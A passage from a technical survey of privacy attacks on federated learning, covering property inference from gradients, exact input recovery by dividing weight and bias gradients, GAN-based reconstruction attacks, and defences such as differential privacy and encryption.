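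Image models have no embedding table, but their gradients also depend on the features the network extracts from its input. The formula for the final layer's gradient, $(p - y)\,h^{\top}$, extends to any fully connected layer. If $h$ holds the features that the layer receives, the gradient of its weights is $\delta\,h^{\top}$, where δ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. At a convolutional layer, similar products add up over positions in the image. An attacker who wants to know whether the photographs show people with glasses doesn't have to work out which entries of the gradient reflect glasses. A classifier can learn this from examples, which the attacker makes as follows:

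1. In each round, download the current joint model.
2. Compute its gradient on a batch of the attacker's own records that have the attribute, and on another batch of records that do not.
3. Label the two gradients and add them to a training set.
4. After enough rounds, train a classifier on this set and apply it to the updates from other clients.

The attacker doesn't need shadow models because it has the real model in every round. Melis and colleagues mostly used a random forest of 50 decision trees, which vote on the result. They shortened the gradients by dividing them into small blocks and keeping only the largest value in each. Training the attack took less than a minute on average. The classifier gives each update a score between 0 and 1, and the attacker averages the scores over all rounds to judge whether a client's whole dataset has the attribute.

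They first tested the attack with two clients and a convolutional network on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people. The labels for race and eyewear come with the dataset. The table gives some of the results, with the correlation between the attribute and the label that the model was learning to predict:

| Model's task | Attribute inferred | Correlation | AUC of the attack |
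|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Race: black | −0.005 | 1.00 |
| Gender | Race: Asian | −0.018 | 0.93 |
| Gender | Sunglasses | −0.025 | 1.00 |
| Smiling | Eyeglasses | −0.083 | 0.97 |
| Eyewear | Race: Asian | −0.119 | 0.91 |

Gender and being black were almost uncorrelated (−0.005), yet the attack on the gender classifier separated the batches by race perfectly. Melis and colleagues plotted the features from each layer to find out why. Images grouped by race in the early layers and by gender only in the later ones. The early layers had learned general visual features, which the later layers narrowed to the task.

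These batches were an easy case because either all 32 photographs had the attribute or none did. Melis and colleagues then tested mixed batches on a gender classifier, using photographs of celebrities to detect whether a particular person appeared in a batch. When half the photographs in a batch showed that person, the AUC was above 0.8 for three of the five people they tested. Detection was easier on Yelp reviews by ten prolific authors, where the AUC was above 0.95 for every author even when that author had written only three in ten of the reviews in a batch.

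The attacker can also tell when an attribute appears in the training data. In one test, photographs in which everyone was the same gender appeared only between steps 500 and 1,500 of training, and the attacker's scores rose when they appeared and fell when they stopped. If a new face appears just after a client returns from a trip, the timing may also be informative.

The attack did not require the model to overfit either. On the student texts, it inferred the author's gender with an AUC of 0.98 after only two epochs, even though the sentiment model performed well on new texts.

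### Training the model to leak more

An attacking client can strengthen the signal through its own uploads. It adds an extra output that predicts the attribute to its copy of the model, then trains the copy on both tasks at once:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{task}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{attribute}}$$

The paper's formula swaps the two weights, but its results treat α = 0 as the passive attack, which is correct only for the version above. The attacker uploads the gradient of this combined loss. The joint model then learns to separate records with the attribute from those without it, which makes it easier to tell from other clients' gradients whether their data has the attribute. When Melis and colleagues tried to detect a person who appeared in half the photographs of a single batch, the AUC rose as α increased. They tested this attack only with two clients, so its effect when many honest clients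 also upload gradients is unknown. They still called the attacker honest-but-curious, because the protocol does not dictate what loss a client minimises.

### What weakens the attack

The attacker needs labelled examples of the attribute. These are easy to find for eyewear or medical specialties, but detecting a particular person requires other photographs of that person, and recognising an author requires a large enough sample of the author's writing. The attack can work with little data, however. Li, Koike-Akino and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Inference Privacy Risks Through Gradients in Machine Learning*, tested the approach on census, medical, speech and face data. With 1,000 auxiliary records and several observed rounds, the AUC ranged from 0.83 to above 0.99. On the census data, 100 auxiliary records were enough for an AUC of 0.92.

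Li and colleagues found that larger batches made the attack more accurate when every record in the batch shared the attribute. If each record's gradient is the sum of a part common to all records with the attribute and a part that varies independently from record to record, averaging $k$ records leaves the common part intact and divides the variance of the other part by $k$. The effect applies to a phone whose records all concern its owner. By contrast, the test for whether a text was in a batch becomes less precise as the batch grows, because it depends on details of a single record.

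Averaging across clients dilutes the signal if the other clients' records lack the attribute. When Melis and colleagues gave only the target and the attacker records with the attribute, the attack's AUC on face photographs was still around 0.8 with 12 clients and fell with more. The attack still identified some Yelp authors accurately with 30 clients, probably because they used unusual combinations of words. Melis and colleagues did not test the thousands of clients that a phone application can involve.

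Under FedAvg, the attacker sees only the sum of the other clients' updates, each the result of several local steps, and has to simulate whole rounds of local training to produce examples for the classifier. Melis and colleagues tested the attack with three and five clients, one of which held a dataset where 80 per cent of the photographs showed the target person. In eight trials with that person and eight without, the scores were clearly higher when the person was present. But the attack worked for only two of the four people they reported on, and they suggested that it fails when the model does not internally separate the relevant features.

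FedAvg offers less protection when the server can see each client's update separately. In *Attribute Inference Attack of Speech Emotion Recognition in Federated Learning Settings* (2021), an attacker inferred speakers' gender from individual updates under both FedSGD and FedAvg. The average recall for the two genders was above 70 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

How much the model has already learned also matters. *Unveiling Privacy Risks*, a replication in TensorFlow Federated, found that property inference worked best for rare attributes and in the first rounds, when updates are large, but membership inference worked better late in training. Training the model beforehand may also weaken property inference. *Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models* (2025) found that age and accent were easy to infer from updates to speech-recognition models, while gender was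 harder. The attack on accents became much weaker when the model had first trained on even a small sample of speech with those accents.

### Whose attribute is it?

A client that attacks the combined update may learn that another client's photographs show a certain person without learning which client has them. Melis and colleagues argued that this can still be a privacy breach, since the photographs may reveal an intimate relationship, and that outside knowledge, such as who knows whom, can help identify the client. Timing can also help identify the client. In one FedAvg test, the attacker's score jumped from near 0 to almost 1 when a client with photographs of a particular person joined at round 250.

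The server may be able to identify the client even with secure aggregation, because different clients take part in each round. Suppose the server tracks one number in the combined update, and each client adds about the same amount to it every time. If clients A and B together give 5, B and C give 7, and A and C give 6, then A contributes 2, B 3 and C 4. Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz (2023), in *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, used this idea in an attack that needs only the joint model from each round and the list of participants. Real contributions vary between rounds, so the attack estimates them from many rounds. They used the attack to find which clients held a given record and which were sabotaging the model, but did not test attributes such as race or eyewear.

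Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, doubts that property inference is usually much of a privacy threat, because a fact about a whole training set, such as its being mainly images of white men, reveals little about any one person in it. He makes an exception for federated learning when a client's records concern one person or a few. If a phone trains on its owner's health measurements, an attribute of the dataset is also an attribute of the owner. His objection is therefore stronger for a hospital with thousands of patients than for a phone, although the hospital might still want to keep facts about its patients as a group confidential.

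### Defences

Shokri and Shmatikov had hoped that sharing only part of the gradient would limit leakage. Melis and colleagues tested this on the student texts, with two clients training a sentiment classifier. These are the AUCs of the attack:

| Attribute inferred | 10% shared | 50% shared | 100% shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's region | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Author's gender | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
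| Whether the review was truthful | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Discarding nine-tenths of the gradient made little difference to the attack. Dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting that switches off random parts of the network at each step, strengthened it. As the dropout rate rose from 10 to 90 per cent, the attack's AUC for inferring the author's region rose from 0.94 to 0.99, while the sentiment model's AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.84. Melis and colleagues attributed the stronger attack to dropout making the remaining features more informative.

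A defence can also look effective only because the attacker has not adapted to it. Li and colleagues discarded 99 per cent of each gradient, which defeated a classifier trained on complete gradients. When the attacker trained the classifier on gradients pruned in the same way, the attack's advantage over guessing recovered to 0.78, compared with 0.94 without any defence, where 1 means perfect inference.

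Differential privacy was a better defense, though its success depended on the attack and the amount of noise. At ε = 96.9 per training step, it stopped an attack that shortened the gradients by keeping the largest value in each block, but an attack using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the gradients vary most, still had an AUC of 0.98. With 15 times as much noise, ε was about 6.5 and the AUC fell to 0.70. Noise strong enough to stop the attacks completely often made the model much less useful.

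Li and colleagues designed their noise to protect single records. Protecting whole clients would formally limit property inference too, but it requires so much noise that a model can learn only with many clients. Melis and colleagues tried it on the face photographs, and the gender classifier failed to learn with any number of clients up to 30. They expected it to need thousands. Google has since used this form of differential privacy for its phone keyboard, Gboard, which has far more clients. The company reported in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) that all of the keyboard's neural next-word prediction models had formal guarantees and that it would require them for future launches of neural language models.

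## Recovering one input from a fully connected layer

In 2017 Phong and colleagues showed that a server can recover an entire client record from a gradient with one division per value. The server needs no candidate record, labelled examples or search. This is the simplest kind of closed-form recovery, and newer attacks such as *No More Guessing* (2026) start from it.

### Dividing one gradient by another

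Take a single neuron, meaning one output of a fully connected layer together with its weights $w_i$ and its bias $b$. These affect the loss $L$ only through the neuron's output, $z = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$. If $w_i$ rises by a small amount, $z$ rises by $x_i$ times that amount. If $b$ rises, $z$ rises by exactly as much. The chain rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\,x_i, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}$$

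The attacker doesn't know $x_i$, but the factor that multiplies it is the bias gradient, which the client also sends. Dividing one by the other returns the input:

$$x_i = \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} \Big/ \frac{\partial L}{\partial b}$$

Suppose the input is (0.2, 0.7, 0.5), the weights are (1, 0.5, 0.3) and the bias is 0.1, so the neuron outputs 0.8. If the correct answer is 1 and the loss is the squared error, the derivative of the loss with respect to the output is 2 × (0.8 − 1) = −0.4. This is also the bias gradient. The weight gradients are −0.4 times the input, which is (−0.08, −0.28, −0.20). The server divides each weight gradient by the bias gradient and recovers the input, (0.2, 0.7, 0.5).

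Everything after the neuron, including further layers, the loss function and the correct label, affects only the number −0.4, which cancels. The attacker therefore doesn't need the label, or even the model's weights.

The division fails if the bias gradient is zero. This happens when the neuron feeds a ReLU and its output is negative, because small changes in the weights then don't affect the loss. It also happens if the model's prediction is so good that the gradient of the loss is zero. But a layer usually has many neurons, and each one with a non-zero bias gradient gives a copy of the input. Enthoven and Al-Ars (2021), in *Fidel*, trained a network with 128 neurons in its first layer on one new image, either a digit or a small colour photograph, and computed all 128 copies. Some were black because their neurons were inactive, and the others showed the image.

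One working neuron is enough to recover the input. In *Minimal Model Structure Analysis for Input Reconstruction in Federated Learning*, Qian, Nassar and Hansen (2020) used a network whose only hidden layer had a single unit. They recovered colour pictures of white blood cells, each with 230,400 values, with an average error per pixel below 0.00000001.

Extra copies of the input help the attacker when the gradients are imprecise or incomplete. *Does the Readout Bypass Leak the Input* (2026), an audit of models that combine quantum and ordinary computing, recommends using the neuron with the largest bias gradient to avoid dividing by a number close to zero. If the client has added noise, the attacker can average the copies, as Zhu and Blaschko (2020) suggest in *R-GAP*. If the client sends only a random part of its update, the attacker can piece the input together from several neurons.

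The server doesn't need to know the learning rate either. If the client sends new weights instead of a gradient, the rate scales every change equally and cancels in the division.

Taking several local steps doesn't protect a client that trains on only one record. Suppose the neuron's bias gradients in three successive steps are −0.4, −0.3 and −0.2. Each step's weight gradients are a multiple of the same input, so their sum is −0.9 times the input, or (−0.18, −0.63, −0.45). The bias gradients also add up to −0.9, and the division again gives (0.2, 0.7, 0.5). *When the Curious Abandon Honesty* (2021) makes this argument for FedAvg. In this case, the server doesn't need the intermediate weights that FedAvg hides. The argument requires plain gradient descent. The Adam optimiser rescales each parameter's step separately, so the weight and bias changes no longer share a common factor.

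### Without a bias gradient

Some layers have no bias, and a client could also withhold the bias gradients. The server then has only (−0.08, −0.28, −0.20), which is the input multiplied by an unknown number. This hardly matters for a picture, because dividing by the entry furthest from zero gives (0.29, 1, 0.71), which is the same picture but brighter. The scale matters more for a medical record, but the attacker can work it out from any entry whose value they already know. The bias works in the same way, since it is in effect the weight of an extra input that always equals 1.

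The loss can also reveal the scale. Yonetani, Boddeti and colleagues, in *Privacy-Preserving Visual Learning Using Doubly Permuted Homomorphic Encryption*, showed this for linear classifiers, which have a single output and separate two classes. If the client trains on one record with the logistic loss, the gradient is

$$-\frac{y\,x}{1+\exp(y\,w^{\top}x)}$$

where $y$ is 1 or −1 depending on the class. The attacker knows $w$ and the direction of $x$, so only one number is missing, and a standard numerical method finds it. Two answers remain, a record in one class or its negative in the other.

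Wang, Liang and He (2024), in *Towards Eliminating Hard Label Constraints in Gradient Inversion Attacks*, extended the idea to classifiers with many classes. In the last layer, the weight gradient for class $r$ is the layer's input $x$ multiplied by the prediction error $p_r - y_r$. The attacker tries a scale for $x$, runs the resulting input through the layer to get probabilities, and uses them and the gradients to calculate the label that scale implies. The right scale gives a label of the expected form, such as 1 for one class and 0 for the others, while a wrong scale generally gives an implausible one.

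With a 50-layer ResNet, their method found the labels of at least 95.6 per cent of the 1,000 images tested from each of three datasets. However, the attacker must know what form the labels take. In one example, the client had spread part of the label's probability over the other classes, and every scale from −2.00 to −1.33 gave a valid set of probabilities.

### With weight regularisation

Many models train with a penalty on large weights, which adds λ$w_i$ to the gradient of each weight, where λ is the strength of the penalty. The bias usually has no such penalty. Dividing the gradients then gives

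$$x_i + \frac{\lambda\,w_i}{\partial L/\partial b}$$

Phong and colleagues described this as the input plus noise. With λ = 0.01, the neuron above has weight gradients of (−0.07, −0.275, −0.197), and the server calculates (0.175, 0.69, 0.49) instead of the true input, (0.2, 0.7, 0.5). The error grows as the bias gradient shrinks, so it is largest for records that the model handles well. If the bias gradient were −0.004, the errors would be a hundred times as large and would hide the record.

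But the server can remove this error if it knows λ, because it also knows the weights and can subtract λ$w_i$ before dividing. In federated learning, the server normally sets the training options, including λ. Yonetani and colleagues considered an attacker who doesn't know the settings and noted that the default values of open-source libraries would be a reasonable guess.

### A digit from 3.89 per cent of the gradients

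Phong and colleagues demonstrated the leak on a 20 × 20 picture of a handwritten digit. Their network had one hidden layer and 10,285 parameters, which matches 25 hidden units and 10 outputs. Each hidden unit has one weight per pixel. When they arranged the gradients of one unit's 400 weights in a 20 × 20 grid, the digit was visible, although these values were only 3.89 per cent of the whole gradient. They did not need the bias gradient, because the digit is recognisable even when all its pixel values are multiplied by the same constant.

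The demonstration by Phong and colleagues undermined the privacy argument for Shokri and Shmatikov's selective sharing, because it showed that the fraction of the gradient a client shares is a poor measure of what it reveals. However, they used the gradient of a single image, while clients in selective sharing send the largest changes from a whole epoch, which wouldn't necessarily include all 400 weights of one unit.

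Later papers differ on how general the result is. Geiping and colleagues describe it as a proof for "a single neuron or linear layer", while Zhu and Blaschko restate it as a theorem about any layer with a bias in a fully connected network. Phong and colleagues began with a single neuron, then observed that the same proportionality holds for the weights entering the first layer of a larger network, as in their demonstration. Their argument also covers a layer inside a deeper network, but there the attacker recovers only the input to that layer.

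They presented the leak as a reason to encrypt gradients. Their system uses additively homomorphic encryption, which lets a server add encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The server learns nothing about any client's gradient, and the model is as accurate as it would be without encryption. Yonetani and colleagues also used their result to argue for encryption, in a system for training image classifiers on people's private photos.

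### Through several fully connected layers

If the first layer of a network is fully connected and has a bias, the server can recover the record from that layer alone, however many layers follow. Geiping and colleagues asked what happens when the early layers have no bias. Their Proposition 3.1 states that the server can still reconstruct the network's input uniquely under two conditions:

- The network contains a fully connected layer with a bias, and every layer before it is also fully connected.
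- For each of these layers, the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output has at least one non-zero entry.

The proof works backwards from the layer with the bias. Suppose a first layer without a bias has two neurons with weights (1, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 1), followed by ReLUs. The input (0.2, 0.7, 0.5) produces the outputs 0.9 and 0.3. A second layer has one neuron with weights (0.5, −1) and a bias, and its bias gradient is −0.4. Each of the neuron's weight gradients is the bias gradient times the matching input, so they are (−0.36, −0.12). Dividing them by −0.4 gives (0.9, 0.3), the output of the first layer.

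The server next computes the derivative of the loss with respect to these two numbers. It multiplies the second layer's weights, which it knows, by the bias gradient and gets (−0.2, 0.4). It uses these two values in place of the missing bias gradients in the first layer. The weight gradients of the first layer's first neuron are (−0.04, −0.14, −0.10), and dividing them by −0.2 gives (0.2, 0.7, 0.5). With more layers, the server repeats the last two calculations until it reaches the network's input.

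The stated conditions don't rule out inactive neurons. The proof treats the derivative after the ReLU as equal to the derivative before it, which is true only if the neuron is active. If a neuron is inactive, its weight gradients are all zero, and dividing them by a non-zero number gives all zeros instead of the input. Chen and Campbell (2022), in *Analysing Training-Data Leakage from Gradients through Linear Systems and Gradient Matching*, give the full condition, which is that at least one neuron must have both a non-zero derivative of the loss with respect to its output and a non-zero slope of its activation function. The omission rarely matters to an attacker, because they have just recovered the layer's outputs and can pick a neuron whose output is positive. For a sigmoid, the attacker also divides by the slope, which is $h(1-h)$ for an output $h$.

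Wang and colleagues removed the need for any bias terms. Their method first recovers the input to the last layer from the form of the label, as described above, then works backwards in the same way. On a four-layer fully connected network, it produced clearer images in less time than two methods that search for the input step by step.

### Several records at once

The examples so far use the gradient of one record. Now suppose that the client's batch also contains the record (0.6, 0.1, 0.9), for which the same neuron has a bias gradient of 0.1. The client sends only the average:

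| | Weight gradients | Bias gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Record (0.2, 0.7, 0.5) | (−0.08, −0.28, −0.20) | −0.4 |
| Record (0.6, 0.1, 0.9) | (0.06, 0.01, 0.09) | 0.1 |
| Average | (−0.01, −0.135, −0.055) | −0.15 |

Dividing the averages gives (0.07, 0.90, 0.37), which equals 4/3 of the first record minus 1/3 of the second. Each record's weight is its share of the total bias gradient, −0.4/−0.3 for the first and 0.1/−0.3 for the second. The weights always add up to 1, but some can be negative, as Bouros and Liavas (2026) show in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*. If the two bias gradients had been −0.4 and 0.39, the weights would have been 40 and −39, and the result would have looked nothing like either record.

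A second neuron gives a different mixture. If its bias gradient is 0.2 for both records, the division returns their average, (0.4, 0.4, 0.7). All such mixtures lie on the straight line through both records, so two different mixtures are enough to find the line. But the server can't tell which points on it are the real records. Requiring every value to lie between 0 and 1, as for pixels, still leaves every point on the line from (0, 1, 0.3) to (0.67, 0, 0.97) possible.

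With more records, the line becomes a plane or a higher-dimensional flat space, and the server needs more neurons to locate it. Qian and colleagues counted equations and unknowns and concluded that recovering a whole batch requires at least as many units in the first layer as records, though they noted that the equations are hard to solve in practice. Later methods use further information to separate the records.

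Sometimes, by chance, only one record in a batch activates a neuron that feeds a ReLU. The other records then contribute nothing to that neuron's gradient, and the division returns the one record exactly. *When the Curious Abandon Honesty* measured how often this happens in a fully connected layer of 1,000 neurons with randomly initialised weights. An attacker who only observed the gradients could individually extract 21.8 per cent of the records in a batch of 100 ImageNet photographs.

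The division still gives a close copy of one record when the others contribute only slightly. If the bias gradients in the example above were −0.4 and 0.01, it would give (0.19, 0.72, 0.49), which is almost the first record. Enthoven and Al-Ars found such a case in a batch of three digits, where one neuron's copy showed a clear 9 with a faint 4 and 5 behind it.

Yonetani and colleagues considered a client whose records all belong to one class, which is likely when a model is learning to detect rare events. With the hinge loss, which ignores records that the model classifies correctly by a safe margin, the gradient of a linear classifier is proportional to the average of the remaining records. From this average, the server learns what those records have in common, but not what any single one contains.

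### Networks that begin with convolutions

The division doesn't work directly on a convolutional layer. A filter reuses its weights across the image, so its gradient mixes the image's patches the way a batch's gradient mixes records. A 5 × 5 filter covers 784 positions in a 32 × 32 image, and dividing its weight gradients by its bias gradient gives one 5 × 5 mixture of 784 patches. Chen and Campbell say this weight reuse is why the exact solution for fully connected layers doesn't apply to convolutional ones.

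Most convolutional networks have a fully connected layer further back, often only the last one, which produces the class scores. If that layer has a bias, the server can recover its input exactly from the gradient of one record, whatever comes before it. This input is the output of the convolutional part of the network, not the image, and how much of the image it reveals depends on the network. Enthoven and Al-Ars tested a small network whose first fully connected layer received 32 filtered and shrunken versions of the image, and handwritten digits were still readable in them.

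Less of the input can be recovered from deeper networks. A large residual network typically averages each feature over the whole image before its last layer, which can reduce a photograph to 2,048 numbers with no record of where anything was. Yonetani and colleagues used an existing method to try to reconstruct photographs from the internal features of another image network. The reconstructions showed the general scene but not details such as the contents of a laptop screen.

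Image classifiers rarely begin with a fully connected layer, so to recover the image itself, an honest-but-curious server has to work back through the convolutions or search for an image that would produce the same gradient. A malicious server could instead put a fully connected layer at the front of the model, which Geiping and colleagues said makes reconstruction nearly trivial.

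## Generative networks that imitate a client's data

In *Deep Models Under the GAN*, Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz (2017) attacked convolutional networks, where dividing gradients does not recover the image. Their attacker is an ordinary client that produces pictures of something it has no data on, such as a face that appears only in another client's photographs. Researchers disagreed about whether such pictures expose the other client's data or only show what the model has learned.

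### Generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image. The discriminator $D$ receives real images $x$ and generated ones, and estimates the probability that each is real. Training alternates between the two on a single objective:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

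$D$ raises this value by giving real images a high probability and generated ones a low probability, while $G$ lowers it by producing images that $D$ scores as real. At the theoretical optimum, the generated images follow the same distribution as the real ones, but training rarely reaches this optimum.

The generator learns only from the discriminator's scores, changing its weights to raise them, and never receives a real image. Hitaj and colleagues compared the generator to a police artist who draws a suspect from a witness's feedback without having seen the face.

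### The joint model as discriminator

In federated learning, the joint model can serve as the discriminator, because other clients have trained it on real images and the attacker downloads a fresh copy every round. The model has an output for each class but none for "real", so the attacker trains the generator to maximise the probability that the model gives to the target class, as *Key Protected Classification for Collaborative Learning* (2019) explains.

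Model inversion, an older technique, pursues the same goal without a generator. It starts from noise and adjusts the pixels until the model is confident that the image belongs to the class. Hitaj and colleagues found that, on a convolutional network for MNIST digits, model inversion produced unclear images while a GAN produced clear digits. A deep network is also confident about many images that people would not recognise, and a search over pixels can easily end at one of them. However, the comparison favoured the GAN because it learned alongside the classifier throughout training, while model inversion used only the finished model.

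Suppose that one client, the victim, holds handwritten 3s and the attacker has none. The attack then runs as follows:

1. All clients train normally until the joint model and their local models reach a set accuracy.
2. The attacker downloads the joint model and trains a generator against a copy of it to produce 3s.
3. The attacker labels these fake 3s as some other class, adds them to its own data, trains its local model on them and uploads the result.
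4. The victim downloads the altered model and trains it on real 3s with the correct label.
5. The attacker returns to step 2 with the new joint model.

The false label makes the victim reveal more. After step 3, the joint model tends to misclassify anything that looks like a 3, which raises the loss on the victim's real 3s. To lower that loss, the model has to learn whatever separates the real 3s from the fakes, such as the exact curve of a stroke. The generator learns those details from the model in the next round. The victim only follows the protocol and has no reason to suspect anything.

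### Digits, faces and horses

Hitaj and colleagues ran the attack on Shokri and Shmatikov's selective-sharing system, using the original code. Their MNIST classifier had two convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and 11 outputs, one for each digit and one for the fakes. A convolutional generator turned 100 random numbers into a 32 × 32 pixel image. The victim held the digits 0 to 4 and the attacker 5 to 9. The attack produced the victim's digits both when the clients exchanged the whole model and when they uploaded and downloaded only 10 per cent of the parameters. Good images began to appear once the model was about 80 per cent accurate. They were much sharper when the attacker trained the shared model on its fakes, under the false label, than when it only observed.

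The second dataset, from AT&T, contained ten greyscale photographs of each of 40 people. In one test, 40 honest clients each held the photographs of one person, and the attacker had no data, so it trained only on images it generated. It still obtained a recognisable likeness of a victim's face. The faces were noisier with two clients and low upload rates, because the model itself was less accurate.

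The paper also shows generated images for the horse class of CIFAR-10, a class of about 6,000 varied photographs. Even if the class had a meaningless name, an attacker could tell from these images that it contained animals, probably horses, rather than cars. But Hitaj and colleagues describe no federated set-up for this example, so it is weak evidence that a client could do the same during joint training. Zhu, Huang and Xie (2024), in *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy*, tried the attack on CIFAR-10 in simulated federated training. The generator failed over 30 rounds, though they had not tuned its settings.

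### Why protecting single records does not stop it

Shokri and Shmatikov had offered differential privacy as an option, and Hitaj and colleagues tested the attack against it. With an ε of 100 or 10 for each uploaded parameter, the model learned more slowly but the generator still produced good images. With an ε of 0.01, both the generator and the training failed.

None of these settings gives a meaningful privacy guarantee, because ε again applies to each parameter. At an ε of 10 per parameter, a client that uploads a tenth of the MNIST classifier's parameters has a total ε of about 106,000 in one epoch. The total exceeds 1,000 even in the setting that stopped the model from learning, because the clients uploaded every parameter. The tests therefore do not show how the attack would perform on a useful model with a strong privacy guarantee for each record.

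Hitaj and colleagues' general argument does not depend on those tests. A model learns a person's face from many photographs, so a guarantee about each photograph does not hide the face. The generated face is a new image, so producing it does not violate the guarantee. They argued that secure aggregation would not help either, since the attacker uses only the joint model.

They expected differential privacy for whole clients to work, but did not know how to build a practical system with it. If only one client holds a class, a guarantee that hides the client's contribution also hides the class, so the model cannot learn to recognise it.

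### The dispute over class representatives

Melis and colleagues replied that the attack produces only class representatives, which resemble the training data here because handwritten 9s all look alike, as do photographs of one person. When they ran a GAN attack on a gender classifier, it produced generic female faces.

They also pointed out the lack of evidence that the attack could distinguish a training image from another image of the same class. Hitaj and colleagues had shown each generated digit beside the victim's most similar training image. A stricter test would also have compared the generated digits with digits the victim never held. If they were equally close to both groups, the attacker would have learned what the digit looks like but nothing specific to the victim's records.

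In a 2017 talk, *Privacy in the Year 2027*, Shmatikov defined a privacy breach as the gap between what a model reveals about a member of its training set and what it reveals about anyone else in the population. By that definition, revealing what a typical 3 looks like is not a breach. Shmatikov had a stake in the question because he co-designed the system that Hitaj and colleagues attacked and co-wrote the reply with Melis.

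The other objection is that the victim in the federated experiments held every training image of the target class. Melis and colleagues argued that the false labels work by making the model overfit its representation of a class to one client's data, and they knew of no real deployment in which one client held a whole class. The survey *Robust and Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Learning* (2021) notes the same assumption. If fifty clients held 3s, the generator could still learn to draw a 3, but the attacker could not tell whose handwriting it resembled.

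Hitaj and colleagues considered it unavoidable that an accurate classifier reveals what its classes look like, and Melis and colleagues doubted that a good classifier could or should hide this. They disagreed about when it violates privacy, and whether it does depends on the class. Generated medical records may be generic and reveal nothing of interest, but if all the victim's patients have cancer, the records will show that. Generated speech may be unintelligible but still reveal the speaker's language.

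The attack is most troubling when each class is one person. If a model learns to recognise each phone's owner, each class consists of similar images on a single phone, which meets both conditions that Melis and colleagues thought unusual. A stranger who obtains a likeness of the owner has learned something private, even if the likeness doesn't copy any photograph. Hitaj and colleagues therefore showed that private information about classes can leak, but given the objections, their results are not evidence that information about individual records leaks.

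### A server that targets one client

*Beyond Inferring Class Representatives* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced mGAN-AI, which moved the attack to the server, where it can look for what sets one client's data apart. The paper describes the server as malicious, but in the main version of the attack it is honest-but-curious.

They objected to the attack by Hitaj and colleagues because a client cannot normally add an output to the joint model for its fake samples, and because its false labels lose most of their effect when the server averages many updates. In their test with 20 clients and the AT&T faces, the attack did not converge, and it made the joint model unstable and less accurate.

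Averaging does not always prevent the attack. With FedAvg and ten clients, Zhu and colleagues obtained clear 3s after three rounds, and with 100 clients the digits were worse but still recognisable. They agreed that the extra output is unrealistic. It is possible in the system Hitaj and colleagues described, where clients declare their own labels, but not where the server fixes the model. *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes a variant in which a client generates digits missing from its own data and gives them incorrect labels. If the model already has those incorrect labels, the attacker needs no new output.

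The discriminator in mGAN-AI has the same layers as the joint model but three kinds of output, which estimate whether an image is real, which class it belongs to and whether it comes from the victim. In each round, the server sets the discriminator's weights to the joint model's weights plus the victim's update, which biases the discriminator towards the victim's data. The server then trains the discriminator on real images from an auxiliary dataset, generated images, and synthetic images that represent each client's data. The generator receives random numbers, a class and an identity label, and learns to produce images that the discriminator scores as real, as members of the requested class and as the victim's.

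### Finding images that match an update

To train the identity output, the server needs examples of each client's data, which it does not have. Wang and colleagues had it search for synthetic images that would cause the same update as the client's real ones. Let $u_t^k$ be the update from client $k$ in round $t$, $\theta_t$ the weights of the joint model and $\mathcal{L}$ its classification loss. A set of images $X_k$ would produce the update

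$$u_t^{X_k} = -\gamma\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(X_k;\theta_t)}{\partial \theta_t}$$

where γ adjusts its size. The server chooses the images that minimise

$$\left\lVert u_t^k - u_t^{X_k}\right\rVert_2 + \lambda \sum_{x \in X_k}\sum_{i,j}\left((x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2\right)^{\beta}$$

The first term is the distance between the observed update and the update the synthetic images would produce. The second, called total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels to discourage noise. Its weight λ was 0.00015 and its exponent β was 1.25. The search starts from random noise and keeps each pixel within its allowed range. It uses L-BFGS, an optimisation method that estimates the curvature of the objective.

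The single-record leak found by Phong's team inspired this update-matching step, but matching updates also works with convolutional layers and batches. Later attacks minimise similar expressions to recover exact records. Wang and colleagues used the synthetic images only to train the discriminator, so the images had to capture what distinguished the clients but did not have to copy any record.

The match is also approximate if a client takes several local steps, because the formula uses one gradient at the starting weights and γ can only rescale that gradient. The paper does not explain how the server chooses the labels needed for the classification loss.

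### Tilted digits and glasses

Wang and colleagues tested whether the generator would reproduce a feature found only in the victim's data. On MNIST, each of ten clients held 100 images of three random digits. The victim's digits were tilted, and so were the generated ones. On the AT&T faces, the victim's photographs showed people wearing glasses, while other clients held photographs of some of the same people without them. The generator produced clear faces, with glasses, of the people in the victim's photographs, and distorted faces of people who were not in them.

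This partly answers the objection about class representatives, because neither the tilt nor the glasses were common to a whole class. But the researchers had made the victim's data differ from everyone else's in one obvious way. They claimed to reconstruct actual training samples but did not compare the generated faces with other photographs of the same people in glasses. The results are therefore better evidence that the attack recovers the style of a client's data than that it recovers any particular record.

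To compare image quality, they calculated the inception score of 400 images from each attack. The score is high when an image classifier recognises each image confidently and the images are varied.

| Images | Inception score |
|---|---|
| Real photographs | 1.55 |
| mGAN-AI, observing only | 1.42 |
| mGAN-AI, isolating the victim | 1.61 |
| Attack by Hitaj and colleagues | 1.18 |
| Model inversion | 1.01 |

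The server isolates the victim by sending it a separate copy of the model, as Nasr and colleagues also did. Images from this version of the attack scored higher than the real photographs, so the score does not measure how closely an image matches the victim's data.

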